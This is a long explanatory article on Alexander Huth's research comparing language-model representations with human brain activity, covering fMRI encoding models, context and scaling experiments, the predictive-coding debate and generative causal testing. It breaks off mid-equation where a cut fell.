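# Alexander Huth on similarities between language models and the brain

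## How the encoding models work, and the 2018 context experiment

Alexander Huth is a neuroscientist who studies how the brain represents the meaning of language. Much of his group's work relies on language models, neural networks that learn to predict words in text. The group takes the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a story and uses them to predict the brain activity of a person listening to the same story. Huth did his doctorate and postdoctoral work in Jack Gallant's laboratory at UC Berkeley and then worked at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2025, according to his own page. He is now an assistant professor of neuroscience and statistics at Berkeley, a post also listed in Stanford Psychology's notice for his 2026 talk at Stanford, *Mapping & Decoding Language Representations in fMRI*.

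The line of work began in 2018, when Huth and his first graduate student, Shailee Jain, found that a language model's record of the preceding words improves these predictions. Researchers can measure whether model features predict brain activity. The idea that models and brains represent similar information is an interpretation of that measurement. The claim that they compute in the same way is much stronger, and prediction alone can't establish it.

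### From a story to a prediction

The brain data come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a slow, indirect sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, and measures each one about every two seconds.

Most earlier experiments on word meaning presented words in isolation. Huth's group instead plays people stories from The Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling show, partly for practical reasons. In Stephen Wilson's podcast episode *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth* (2023), Huth recalled that he and Wendy de Heer, a fellow graduate student, first recorded themselves reading stories at exactly one word per second, so that they would know when each word occurred. The recordings were excruciating to listen to. They also did very badly on the group's usual test of a stimulus, which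 is to play the same recording to the same person twice and see how well each voxel's two responses agree. A single Moth story, however, produced reliable responses across much of the brain.

Huth acknowledges that with natural speech, a model can't always identify which property of a story drives a voxel, because the properties tend to occur together. For example, a quarrel between two characters may also be loud and fast. Sometimes only a more focused experiment can separate their effects.

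An encoding model is a regression that predicts a voxel's activity from features of what the person hears.

1. Transcribe the story and align the transcript with the audio, to find the moment at which the speaker says each word.
2. Turn each word into a list of numbers, its features. A particular way of doing this is a feature space.
3. Resample the features to the scanner's rate. In the 2018 data the storytellers get through about six words per scan, so a low-pass filter (a Lanczos filter) smooths the word-by-word numbers into one list per scan.
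4. Copy the features at delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity.
5. For each voxel separately, fit one weight for every feature at every delay.
6. Predict the responses to a story that played no part in the fitting, and compare the prediction with the recording.

In symbols, the model is f(S) = g(S)β, where S is the story, g turns words into features, and β holds the weights, with one column for each voxel. Encoding performance for a voxel is r = corr(actual, predicted), the correlation between its recorded and predicted responses to the held-out story. Everything after g is a weighted sum, so a feature space performs well only if the relevant information is in a form that a weighted sum can use. Two feature spaces can therefore contain exactly the same information and still differ in encoding performance, which matters for the 2018 result.

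Many fMRI studies assume one standard curve for how blood oxygen rises and falls, instead of using separate delays. Huth told Wilson that the standard curve predicts rather badly, because the response has a different shape in different parts of the brain. Using four delays lets the regression estimate the shape from the data. An earlier study of people watching films used three delays, starting at 4 seconds, but responses to language begin sooner.

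This flexibility is expensive. The group's standard word features had 985 numbers per word, and 985 × 4 = 3,940 weights for every voxel. The 2018 data offered about 4,000 time points per person. With almost as many unknowns as observations, ordinary least squares could reproduce nearly every wiggle in the fitting data, noise included, and would then do badly on a new story. The group therefore uses ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

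‖R − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where R is the voxel's recorded response and X holds the delayed features. The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. A larger λ means a heavier penalty, and the researchers choose its value by checking how well the fit predicts stretches of data left out of it.

If a feature space predicts a voxel's response to a new story, the group takes this as evidence that the voxel's activity is related to those features in some way. This wording is suitably loose, because the voxel might represent the features themselves or only something correlated with them in stories.

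### The 2016 map and what it left out

The baseline for the 2018 experiment came from Huth's work in Gallant's laboratory, which Huth, de Heer and colleagues published as *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016). Their features were word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on which other words it tends to occur with in a large body of text. A word's list is the same whatever words surround it, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. A model that has learned a voxel's response to "dog" can therefore reasonably predict its response to "wolf", even if "wolf" never appeared in the stories used to fit the model.

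The embeddings predicted responses across large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. Huth and colleagues used the fitted weights to make an atlas of which kinds of meaning go with activity in which areas. Most areas specialise in particular groups of related concepts, and the layout looked consistent from person to person. Surprisingly, the models predicted the right hemisphere about as well as the left, although language loss after brain injury typically follows damage on the left. In the conversation with Wilson, Huth interprets this to mean that many of the mapped areas probably handle a stage after the one that links words to meanings, and are involved in thinking about whatever the words brought up. The atlas shows where activity correlates with meaning, but it doesn't establish which areas a person needs to understand speech.

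The model also has the obvious flaw of treating the response to each word as independent of the other words. Its predicted response to a story is the sum of the responses to the individual words, delayed and smoothed. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words and take a couple of seconds to say, so after smoothing, their features and predicted responses are nearly the same. A listener following the story presumably responds to the two sentences differently.

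### Adding context

In *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, Jain and Huth (2018) replaced the word embedding with contextual representations. These are a language model's internal numbers for a word, and they depend on the words before it. Huth says the group had by then spent about five years trying variations on word embeddings without finding one that worked better.

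The language model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that was common before today's transformers took over. An LSTM takes in words one at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that it updates with each word. Jain and Huth's network had three layers stacked on top of one another. If h(i, l) is the state of layer l after word i, then

h(i, l) = LSTM( h(i, l−1), h(i−1, l) )

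so each layer combines what the layer below has just computed for the current word with its own state after the previous word. Layer 1 has no layer below it and receives the word's embedding instead, the same 985-number embedding as in the 2016 model. Jain and Huth trained the network to predict the next word in over 20 million words of Reddit comments, chosen because their conversational style resembles spoken stories. No brain data entered this training. Each layer's state also had 985 numbers, which means that every encoding model in the comparison had the same number of weights, and a better score could not come from having more of them.

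The brain data were recordings of six people listening to 11 Moth stories, which contained over two hours of speech and roughly 23,800 words. For every word, Jain and Huth fed the network that word and a fixed number of the words before it, called the context length, and read out the state of one layer. For "dog" in "this is my dog", the network receives only "dog" at context length 0, "my dog" at length 1, and the whole phrase at length 3. They used every length from 0 to 19 with each of the three layers, which gave 60 feature spaces. They fitted a full set of encoding models for each feature space and tested them on a 10-minute story.

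To compare feature spaces, the researchers gave each one a single score. For each voxel they computed r × |r|, which is the share of variance explained, with a minus sign if the correlation was negative. They added this up over all the voxels in each person's brain and averaged the totals over the six people. Nearly all of the 60 variants scored higher than the word embedding. Scores rose with context length in all three layers and levelled off after 10 to 15 words. The best models used layer 2 with long context.

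The layers behaved quite differently, however:

| Layer | With no context | As context grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well above the word embedding | Improves modestly |
| 2 | About level with the word embedding | Jumps with a single word of context and is the best layer from then on |
| 3 | Below the word embedding | Improves the most |

Part of the LSTM's advantage comes from a better word embedding rather than from context. In the first row, where the context length is 0, the network has received only the current word's embedding, so layer 1 can only transform that embedding and has no information that the baseline lacks. It still predicts brain activity substantially better than the baseline, probably because learning to predict the next word rearranged the embedding into a form that lets a weighted sum extract more information. Layer 2 shows the effect of context more clearly, because it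 starts roughly level with the baseline and outperforms it only when given some context.

Jain and Huth attributed the levelling-off after 10 to 15 words to the LSTM, although it could also reflect a limit on how much earlier context affects the brain's responses. They had trained the network on sequences of only 20 words, and its ability to predict the next word in the stories levelled off in much the same way. They also took this similarity to suggest that better language models make better encoding models, which later comparisons with larger models bore out.

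### Does it have to be the right context?

Longer context might help for reasons unrelated to what the listener heard. To test this, Jain and Huth gave words the wrong context and refit the encoding models.

In the swapped-context control, each word gets the representation computed for another occurrence of the same word. For example, the features for "dog" in "this is my dog" might be replaced with those the LSTM produced for "dog" in "I saw the dog". The word is the same and the new context is still ordinary English, but the person had not just heard that context. Where a word occurred several times, Jain and Huth picked the occurrence whose context shared the fewest words with the original. Words that occurred only once, under 6% of the total, kept their own context. The swap reduced performance markedly, and more in the higher layers than in layer 1. It should have had little effect if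 the LSTM's only contribution were a better all-purpose representation of each word.

In the cruder random-context control, the network received a nonsensical string of words followed by "dog", and the result went into the regression. Performance suffered again, and most of these models did worse than the plain word embedding. Only layer 1 still did better. That fits the idea that much of layer 1's advantage comes from the current word.

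The swap is the more convincing of the two tests, and a reviewer seems to have prompted it. In the reviews posted by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, the third reviewer objected that the random-context result was to be expected. The reviewer reasoned that the network had learned from real language, so gibberish would spoil its output whether or not context matters to the brain. The reviewer asked for a comparison of the same word in two different contexts, and Jain and Huth supplied the swap in their reply.

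The reviewer then raised another problem and still recommended rejection, disagreeing with the other two reviewers. The longer the context, the more likely the current word has already appeared in it, especially if the word is "the" or "and". The representation at long context lengths might then predict better simply because it contains more of the current word. The swap doesn't rule this out, since it doesn't match the number of repetitions.

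This complaint about the controls is fair, but it has trouble explaining the main result. At context length 0, the representation depends only on the current word. If more information about the current word were what helped, length 0 should do best, but in every layer it did worse than the longest context. Layer 2's sharp jump at a context length of one word is also hard to explain by repetition, because people rarely say the same word twice in a row. Repetition could still explain some of the slower rise after that, and a swap with matched repetitions would have shown how much. The reviewer's complaint that the comparison wasn't tested against chance is harder to answer.

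### Which areas depend on context

The results varied across the brain, so Jain and Huth also compared how well short and long context predicted each voxel's responses. Short context did better in auditory cortex, as one would expect of an area that mostly processes the sound of the current word. It also did better in patches of Broca's area and the left temporo-parietal junction. Long context did better in most other voxels, including most in higher-level language areas. Earlier experiments had found a similar ordering of brain areas by scrambling a story's words, sentences or paragraphs and seeing which areas stopped responding.

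Jain, Vo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Interpretable multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech* that context length is an indirect way to measure a voxel's timescale. A representation built from 64 words still contains the latest word, so it can accurately predict a voxel that depends only on that word. When they repeated the procedure on new recordings, some voxels in auditory cortex appeared to favour long context, although their scores had stopped improving after four words. They instead built the timescale into the network, an LSTM. Each LSTM unit has a forget gate, which controls how much of its memory survives the next word. Setting the gate's bias to −log(e^(1/T) − 1) makes the unit keep a fraction e^(−1/T) of its memory at each step, so about 37% is left after T words. A voxel's timescale is then the average of T over the units, taken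 on a log scale and weighted towards units with large regression weights. With six people and 27 stories (about 57,900 words), the estimates ran from short in auditory cortex to long in the inferior parietal region, and they lengthened towards the front of the prefrontal cortex. These results broadly agree with the scrambling experiments and give much finer detail.

The 2020 data don't show the improvement with longer context reported in 2018. In Jain and colleagues' *Supplementary Material*, the average correlation for an ordinary LSTM was 0.029 with no context, 0.027 with eight words and 0.021 with 64. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the later one used a differently trained network and a plain average of r over all voxels, which gives less weight to the well-predicted ones than the 2018 score did. The resampling step may matter too. For features that change slowly, the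 older filtering method produces numbers that mostly reflect how fast the speaker is talking. Replacing it with a smoother interpolation, without changing the multi-timescale network, raised the average correlation from 0.035 to 0.068.

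## Comparisons across many models: why language models predict brain activity

The 2018 experiment compared variants of a single network. Later studies use the same method to fit many models to the same brain recordings and look for what the successful ones have in common. These comparisons are correlational, so if models with a certain property tend to predict brain activity better, the property may be the reason or may only accompany it. Most of the dispute has been about one property, how well a model predicts the next word.

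### A map of 100 feature spaces

In *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021), Antonello, Vo and colleagues compared 100 feature spaces with one another before turning to the brain. These included word embeddings, the layers of five language models and two translation models, and the outputs of networks that label words by part of speech or pick out names. To see how much information the feature spaces share, they measured how well a simple network could convert each one into each of the others.

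A straight conversion would favour feature spaces with more numbers per word, so they used a bottleneck of fixed size:

1. Describe the text, about 54,000 words of Moth stories, with a standard set of word embeddings called GloVe.
2. For each feature space, train a linear network to squeeze the GloVe description into 20 numbers and rebuild the feature space from them. The 20 numbers keep whatever part of the input that feature space needs most.
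3. For every pair A and B, train another linear network to rebuild B from the 20 numbers made for A.
4. For each target B, compare the sources on a held-out story. If A comes closer to B than C does on 75% of the test samples, A scores 0.75/0.25 = 3 against C. A standard ranking method combines these head-to-head scores.

This produces a 100-by-100 table of how well each feature space converts into the others. Two dimensions stand out, explaining 22% and 10% of the variance. The first runs from word embeddings, through the labelling tasks and the middle layers of language models, to the embedding of the next word. The layers of a next-word model fall along this dimension in order. The structure is "low-dimensional" only in a relative sense, since about two-thirds of the variance lies outside these two dimensions.

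The researchers then fitted encoding models for all 100 feature spaces to brain recordings from five people, who had each heard about five hours of stories. They held out two feature spaces at a time and used the other 98 to learn how a feature space's entries in the table relate to its pattern of encoding performance across the brain. They then used this relationship to match the two held-out feature spaces to their patterns. For every feature space, they matched over 90% of its pairings correctly in at least three of the five people. Knowing how a feature space relates to the others is therefore enough to forecast roughly which parts of the brain it will predict well.

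The embedding of the next word is far from the embedding of the current word in the table, but the two predict fMRI data almost equally well because the blood-oxygen signal blurs together two to five words. This makes it hard to tell from fMRI alone whether a response is to the word a person is hearing or to the next one.

### Larger models and longer recordings

Jain and Huth had suspected that better language models make better encoding models. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth tested this in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), with models far larger than the ones neuroscientists were using. They mainly used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The brain data came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, which gave roughly 33,000 time points per voxel.

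Encoding performance rose by about 15% between the 125-million-parameter model and the 30-billion-parameter model. The growth was logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 4.4% in the fitted trend. Performance levelled off above 30 billion parameters. Antonello and colleagues suspect that the regression had too little data for the larger models. A layer of the 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 numbers per word, so with four delays the regression has to fit 28,672 weights for each voxel. The next larger model has 9,216 numbers per word and needs 36,864 weights, which is more than the number of time points. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that very large models are less like the brain.

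More scanning improved encoding performance much more than larger models did. With the smallest OPT model, using ten times as many stories raised performance by 122%. This is a good reason to record a few people for many hours, as Huth's group does, when the aim is accurate prediction.

How much room is left depends on the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the brain data. The researchers estimated it from a story that each person heard ten times. The part of a voxel's response that repeats is signal (SP) and the rest is noise (NP), so after averaging N repeats, even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only

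CC_max = 1 / √(1 + NP/(N × SP))

The encoding model built on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT came close to this limit in the precuneus, in higher auditory cortex and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. Its predictions had a lot of room for improvement in the angular gyrus, which many researchers associate with high-level meaning. These scores leave out the first 100 seconds of each test story, where slow drifts in the signal can inflate performance.

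According to the paper's introduction, a model that predicts accurately across new stimuli "must use similar representations to the brain". Accurate prediction isn't enough to show this, since even a score close to the noise ceiling could come from features that are only correlated with the relevant ones.

The effect of size also appears in direct recordings of the brain. *Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2026) analysed 160 language-sensitive electrodes in eight epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Across models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found the same logarithmic growth, with a plateau at around 7 billion. Larger models usually also get more training text, so the researchers looked separately at one family whose members had all learned from the same text, and size still helped. It also helped after they cut every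 model's features down to the same number of dimensions, although overall performance was lower. They attribute the plateau to the largest models picking up rare features of language that hardly occur in a 5,000-word podcast.

### The case for predictive coding

Larger language models are better at predicting the next word, so an obvious explanation for why language models predict brain activity is that the brain also predicts the next word. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. If this holds for language, next-word models would fit brain data well because they and the brain share an objective.

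Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) give good evidence for this view in *The neural architecture of language*. They compared many models and found that those better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain measurements. They took this as a sign that prediction is a fundamental part of how people process language.

Timing provides a more direct argument. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people listening to a podcast. They used each word's embedding to predict brain activity before the speaker began to say the word. The predictions were better than chance as early as two seconds ahead, and were better for words that were easy to guess, as one would expect if the brain activates a likely word in advance. Because neighbouring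 words are related, one control gave each word a list of random numbers in place of its embedding and removed word pairs that occurred more than once. The early signal remained.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used fMRI from 304 people who each heard about 26 minutes of stories on average. They added the representations of seven upcoming words to an encoding model based on GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. This improved the correlation with brain activity by 23% on average. The gain was largest when the window of added words ended eight words ahead, about three seconds of speech. Using random representations instead gave no gain. The distance that gave the largest gain was longer in the prefrontal cortex than in temporal areas, which fits a hierarchy in which higher areas predict further ahead. Caucheteux and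 colleagues also trained GPT-2 further to predict both the next word and its own representation of the word eight places ahead. This improved the fit in several frontal and parietal areas by more than 2%.

### Feature discovery

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept most of these measurements but object to what people infer from them. In their view, predicting the next word is just one of many tasks that lead a network to discover useful features of language. A network that predicts words well has to learn features such as parts of speech, topics, and which noun a pronoun refers to. If the brain also represents some of these features, for whatever purpose, the network's features will predict brain activity.

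Antonello and Huth first repeated the comparison between models, using 97 feature spaces and recordings of five people. Next-word skill and encoding performance correlated at r = 0.847, which replicates the earlier finding. They then used the 2021 method to score each feature space for generality, meaning how well it converts into the others on average. Generality correlated with encoding performance at r = 0.864, which is not significantly different. They don't claim that generality is the right explanation for the fit, but they argue that next-word skill is neither the only explanation nor even the best, and that it's impossible to tell from such similar correlations which property is the cause.

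To show how little such a correlation proves, they tested an implausible explanation. They scored each feature space on how well it converts into the features of a network that translates English into German, and this score correlated with encoding performance at r = 0.780. By the reasoning used for next-word prediction, the brain's language system might exist to translate into German, though none of the participants spoke German fluently. A common cause is much more plausible, since features that contain many kinds of linguistic information are useful for translation, next-word prediction and predicting brain activity.

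The other main analysis compares layers within a single model, so differences in training can't affect the comparison. GPT-2's ability to predict the next word improves almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but encoding performance peaks 60% to 80% of the way through and then drops sharply. The last layer could still be the best match for some small area that makes predictions, which is all that predictive coding requires. To test this, Antonello and Huth fitted three encoding models to every voxel, using the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the twelfth, or both. Any variance that the joint model explains beyond the ninth layer alone must come from the twelfth. This additional variance was not significant anywhere in the cortex, and on average it was slightly negative because the extra features added noise to the regression. The ninth layer did explain some variance that the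 twelfth did not.

Hong and colleagues found the same rise and fall across layers in their electrode recordings. In the largest of their models trained on the same text, layers in the first quarter fitted most electrodes best. They suggest that a model first builds abstract features of the text and then narrows them down to a prediction of the next word in its later layers.

The layer result is strong evidence that better next-word prediction does not always make a better model of the brain. It is weaker evidence about whether the brain predicts at all, because the ninth layer already contains much information about the next word, and the analysis tests only whether the additional information in the twelfth layer helps. The brain might also predict ideas rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this quite plausible, but they object that the theory becomes too vague to test unless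 its supporters say what measurements would count against it. They also grant that fMRI may be too coarse to detect the effects of prediction.

They state that none of their results are evidence against predictive coding. Encoding scores would be good whether the brain predicts or merely represents the same general features, so the scores give little reason to prefer either account. Other evidence for prediction, such as the brain's larger responses to unexpected words, doesn't depend on encoding scores.

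They are also sceptical about the studies that use upcoming words, because information that helps to predict the next word may be in the brain for some other reason. In one check, Caucheteux and colleagues replaced the real upcoming words with words that GPT-2 had generated, and got a smaller but similar gain. GPT-2 generated these words only from the preceding text, so the listener had already heard everything the gain depended on. The listener's brain may have been using what it had heard to predict upcoming words, or only representing it.

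### Signals before a word begins

Antonello and Huth's argument left open whether the early signal that Goldstein and colleagues found could arise without any prediction. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2025, revised March 2026). They first reproduced the early signal with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and tracks activity much faster than fMRI. Their main data came from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. As in the earlier study, a word's embedding predicted brain activity from before the word began, and did so better for predictable words.

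They then ran the same analysis without brain data, replacing it with the text's word embeddings in one version and the sound of the recording in another. Both versions showed the early signal and the advantage for predictable words, even though neither a fixed list of word embeddings nor a sound recording can predict anything. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

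This happens because the regression can use relations between neighbouring words. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the features of "Holmes" are a good predictor of what the listener heard a moment earlier. Any system that registers "Sherlock" as it is spoken will then appear to anticipate "Holmes".

Removing these relations was difficult. Deleting repeated word pairs, as Goldstein and colleagues had done, did not remove the early signal from the sound recordings. Schönmann and colleagues also tried a stricter correction, subtracting from each word's embedding everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. The corrected embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The corrected embedding for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so a regression that predicts sounds can learn which ones tend to come before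 it.

A second MEG dataset, with 27 people, makes the case more convincing. Its speech was computer-generated, with artificial changes in speed and added pauses. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain data, though the smaller amount of data per person may also have contributed to its absence in the brain data.

Schönmann and colleagues show that the early signal can be explained without prediction, but they don't rule out that prediction plays a part. They suggest using the stimulus as a benchmark, so that brain activity before a word would be evidence of prediction if it contained more information about that word than the preceding speech does. Their MEG data did not pass this test, though they think cleaner recordings from electrodes might. They also point to much other work suggesting that people do predict language.

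In *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary in eLife, Antonello agrees with their conclusion. He describes encoding methods as "still correlational in nature" and recommends adding experiments that test causes. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-authored the feature-discovery paper, but the control analyses are persuasive without his endorsement.

### Which features of a model matter

If the feature discovery explanation is right, the match between language models and the brain should depend mainly on broad features of language and much less on fine details specific to one model. Two 2026 studies examine which parts of a model's representation predict brain activity.

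Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, looked for the smallest set of directions (weighted combinations of features) in a model's feature space that predicts brain activity as well as the full space does. They fitted an ordinary encoding model, found the few directions that accounted for most of its predictions, and fitted a new encoding model with those alone. In two sets of electrode recordings and one fMRI dataset, 1% to 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough, or about 20 directions on average for the podcast recordings. Directions learned from some participants also worked well for a participant left out of the search, so they are largely shared between people.

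These directions differ from the ones along which the model's own representations vary most. Paris and Finn generally needed hundreds of the latter, which they found with principal component analysis, to reach similar performance. The small number is also less informative than it looks, because they found it even for an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They note that it may partly reflect how little signal brain recordings contain.

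Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tested generality more directly in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder arranges about 32,000 features in nested groups. The first group must roughly reconstruct the model's state by itself, and each later group adds finer detail. The researchers used a regression to select features that predict the responses of eight people to 200 sentences. In the brain's language areas, the regression strongly favoured the first 128 features, 0.4% of the total.

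This supports feature discovery, but "general" means something different in each study. Antonello and Huth call a feature space general if it converts well into many others. Lepori and colleagues call a feature general if it helps reconstruct a single model's state across many texts, and they did not test whether it is useful for other tasks. Their result is also compatible with Paris and Finn's, because the few directions that predict the brain could be particular combinations of broad features without being the directions of greatest variance. Lepori and colleagues caution that a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and may hide responses to finer features.

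One of their findings fits the feature-discovery account less neatly. They added each sentence's average surprisal to every encoding model. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigned to it. In the language areas of the frontal lobe, surprisal alone predicted responses relatively well, and in the middle frontal gyrus the other features did not significantly improve the predictions. Those features clearly improved predictions in temporal areas. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets. A supporter of predictive coding could interpret the frontal result as a response to prediction errors. Lepori and colleagues treat surprisal as a measure of how hard a sentence is to process, and an unexpected word may be hard to process because the brain had predicted something else or because the word is difficult to fit into the sentence.

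## Experiments with new stimuli and readable features

The comparisons between models all rely on existing recordings. They also don't show what a voxel responds to, because an encoding model consists of thousands of weights on numbers with no obvious meaning. Huth's group has tried turning an encoding model into a short description that they can test with a new scan, and has built encoding models from the answers to yes/no questions. Other experiments use specially constructed texts to look for differences between people and language models.

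### From a voxel to a story

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced generative causal testing in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, which Nature Neuroscience has accepted. For a single voxel, the method works like this:

1. Fit two encoding models to recordings of a person who has listened to about 20 hours of stories. One uses features from Meta's LLaMA and the other from OPT, both with 30 billion parameters. Continue only if the voxel's correlation on held-out stories is above 0.15, which leaves roughly the best-predicted 40%.
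2. Run the LLaMA-based encoding model on a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and rank them by predicted response.
3. Give GPT-4 a random 30 of the top 50 phrases and ask what they have in common. It proposes five candidate explanations.
4. Have GPT-4 write new phrases for each candidate, and keep the candidate whose phrases get the highest predicted response. For some voxels in the visual system, the winner was "food preparation".
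5. Have GPT-4 write a story in which each paragraph concentrates on a different voxel's explanation.
6. Show the story to the same person in the scanner, and compare the voxel's response during its own paragraph with its response during the others.

The first four steps only describe the encoding model. If that model is wrong about the voxel, these steps will produce a plausible but wrong explanation, and only the second scan can reveal the error.

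Antonello and colleagues tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more during their own paragraph, and the average increase over all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations. They estimated a maximum possible increase of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels, so the explanations produced perhaps 30% to 50% of the maximum. The effect was significant in each person and persisted when the task changed from listening to reading, so it is unlikely that the voxels were responding to the sound of the words.

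These voxels were a favourable sample. The researchers picked them by hand, for variety, from the 40 in each person on which the LLaMA and OPT encoding models agreed most closely, and voxels with closer agreement tended to show larger effects in the scanner. In the cases that failed, GPT-4's paragraphs still matched their explanations and the encoding models still predicted a strong response, so the researchers attribute the failures mostly to the encoding models. An encoding model that scores well on held-out stories can evidently still be wrong about text written for an experiment.

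The method also works on whole regions. It recovered several known specialities, such as body parts for an area that responds to bodies. The retrosplenial cortex, the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area were harder to tell apart because all three respond to places, and paragraphs written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers then searched for explanations that should raise the response of one region while suppressing the other two, and scanned again. Location names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" selectively activated the parahippocampal place area. The best candidate for the occipital place area, "spatial positioning and directions", still activated all three. In *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, its announcement of the paper, Microsoft Research writes that the method "teased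 the three apart", which overstates the result.

The first-round explanation for the parahippocampal place area was "scenes and settings". The second search linked the region to unappetizing food, but that search was for whatever best separates the region from its two neighbours, which need not be what the region mainly does.

Antonello and colleagues also looked for unmapped regions in the prefrontal cortex of two participants. They laid out a grid of circular patches, each with about 1,000 voxels, and kept the patches on which the two encoding models agreed. In one participant, 47 of 73 patches responded significantly more to text that matched the explanation for that patch, as did 21 of 128 in the other. Patches in similar places in both participants responded to dialogue (words such as "said" and "told"), to clock times, to measurements such as "fifty feet", and to one person noticing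 another.

The counts overstate the number of separate regions. The first participant's grid began with 582 patches, which together would contain about six times as many voxels as the whole cortex, so the patches must overlap heavily. The agreement in location between the two participants is better evidence, although most of the second participant's patches failed the test.

The researchers also used the method to argue that some regions are alike. They searched for text that would activate one of five areas in the brain's language network while suppressing the others, and found none. This supports the view that the areas have similar functions, but a failed search is only convincing if the method reliably finds differences where they exist, and the method also failed to find selective text for the occipital place area.

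In this method, "causal" refers to the text's effect on the voxel's response. The researchers chose each paragraph's topic and the response changed, so something in the paragraph caused the change. In the original recordings, by contrast, topics came in whatever combinations the storytellers used. The researchers did not manipulate the brain or the workings of the language model, so the experiment can't explain how either one processes words.

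It also leaves open which part of a paragraph mattered, since a passage about preparing food will probably mention hands, tools and kitchens too. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, in *From Activation to Causality*, point out that with images, too, a region may respond strongly to a concept only because of other cues that tend to accompany it. Antonello and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing one of their explanations, "birthdays". They think it more plausible that the voxel responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

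### Thirty-five questions

Generative causal testing still starts from opaque features. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) replaced these with answers to yes/no questions. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 606 questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", and had language models answer each one for every ten-word stretch of the 20 hours of stories. The answers, coded as 1 or 0, go into the usual regression. A selection procedure cut the list to 35 questions, mostly about touch, visual scenes, numbers, planning, communication, and beliefs or values.

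With these 35 features, the average correlation for the three main participants was 0.097, 13.9% higher than with the 985-number word embedding behind the 2016 map. When Singh and colleagues added five people with less data, the questions outperformed LLaMA's internal features by 12.0% on average. The advantage grew to 43% when they fitted the encoding models on only five stories.

If 35 answers predict fMRI responses about as well as a language model's much longer list of internal numbers, then most of what those numbers contribute is probably broad information about what the text describes. This fits the feature-discovery account well and weakens the case for a shared way of computing. The language model only labels the text here, and a person with enough time could do the same, so the features don't depend on how the model arrives at its answers.

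Whether the questions really do as well is less certain. Samuel Nastase, who co-wrote Goldstein and colleagues' study of signals before word onset, raised several doubts in a generally favourable review, posted in Nastase's *Open reviews* (2026):

- LLaMA received only ten words of context, to match the questions, which handicaps a model that can use more.
- Before fitting, Singh and colleagues reduced about 100,000 voxels per person to 100 components, which may favour a model with few features.
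- The result varied between people. LLaMA clearly did better in one of the three main participants, and the questions' advantage in another disappeared when the comparison used all voxels.
- The researchers chose the 35 questions using all the fitting data and then tested them with only five stories, so the 43% advantage may be inflated. In absolute terms it is also a difference of only about 0.01 in correlation.
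- A selection of 35 LLaMA features might do equally well, in which case the advantage would come from having fewer features and not from their being readable.

Nastase doesn't expect these choices to change the overall results much. But in the causal-testing study, LLaMA's features reached an average correlation of 0.132 in what appear to be the same three people, well above the questions' 0.097. The studies fitted their models differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but something in the later setup probably lowered LLaMA's score. The evidence supports at most Nastase's more modest claim that the questions perform "on par with LLM embeddings" and are easier to interpret.

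Another advantage of the readable features is that each question's weights form a map of the cortex that researchers can check. Singh and colleagues compared 27 of the maps with Neurosynth, an automated summary of published fMRI results. The correlation was positive for 26 of them, although the average was only 0.17. Maps from different people correlated at 0.30. The researchers also scanned one participant again, using paragraphs written for each question. The responses correlated with the maps at 0.16 over the whole cortex and at 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels. The maps are therefore partly reproducible, most clearly where the encoding model works best.

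Nastase doubts that such maps explain much. The questions are a convenient choice for the experimenter, but the brain need not divide up language in the same way. If X holds the answers and β the weights, then for any rotation R,

Xβ = (XR)(Rᵀβ)

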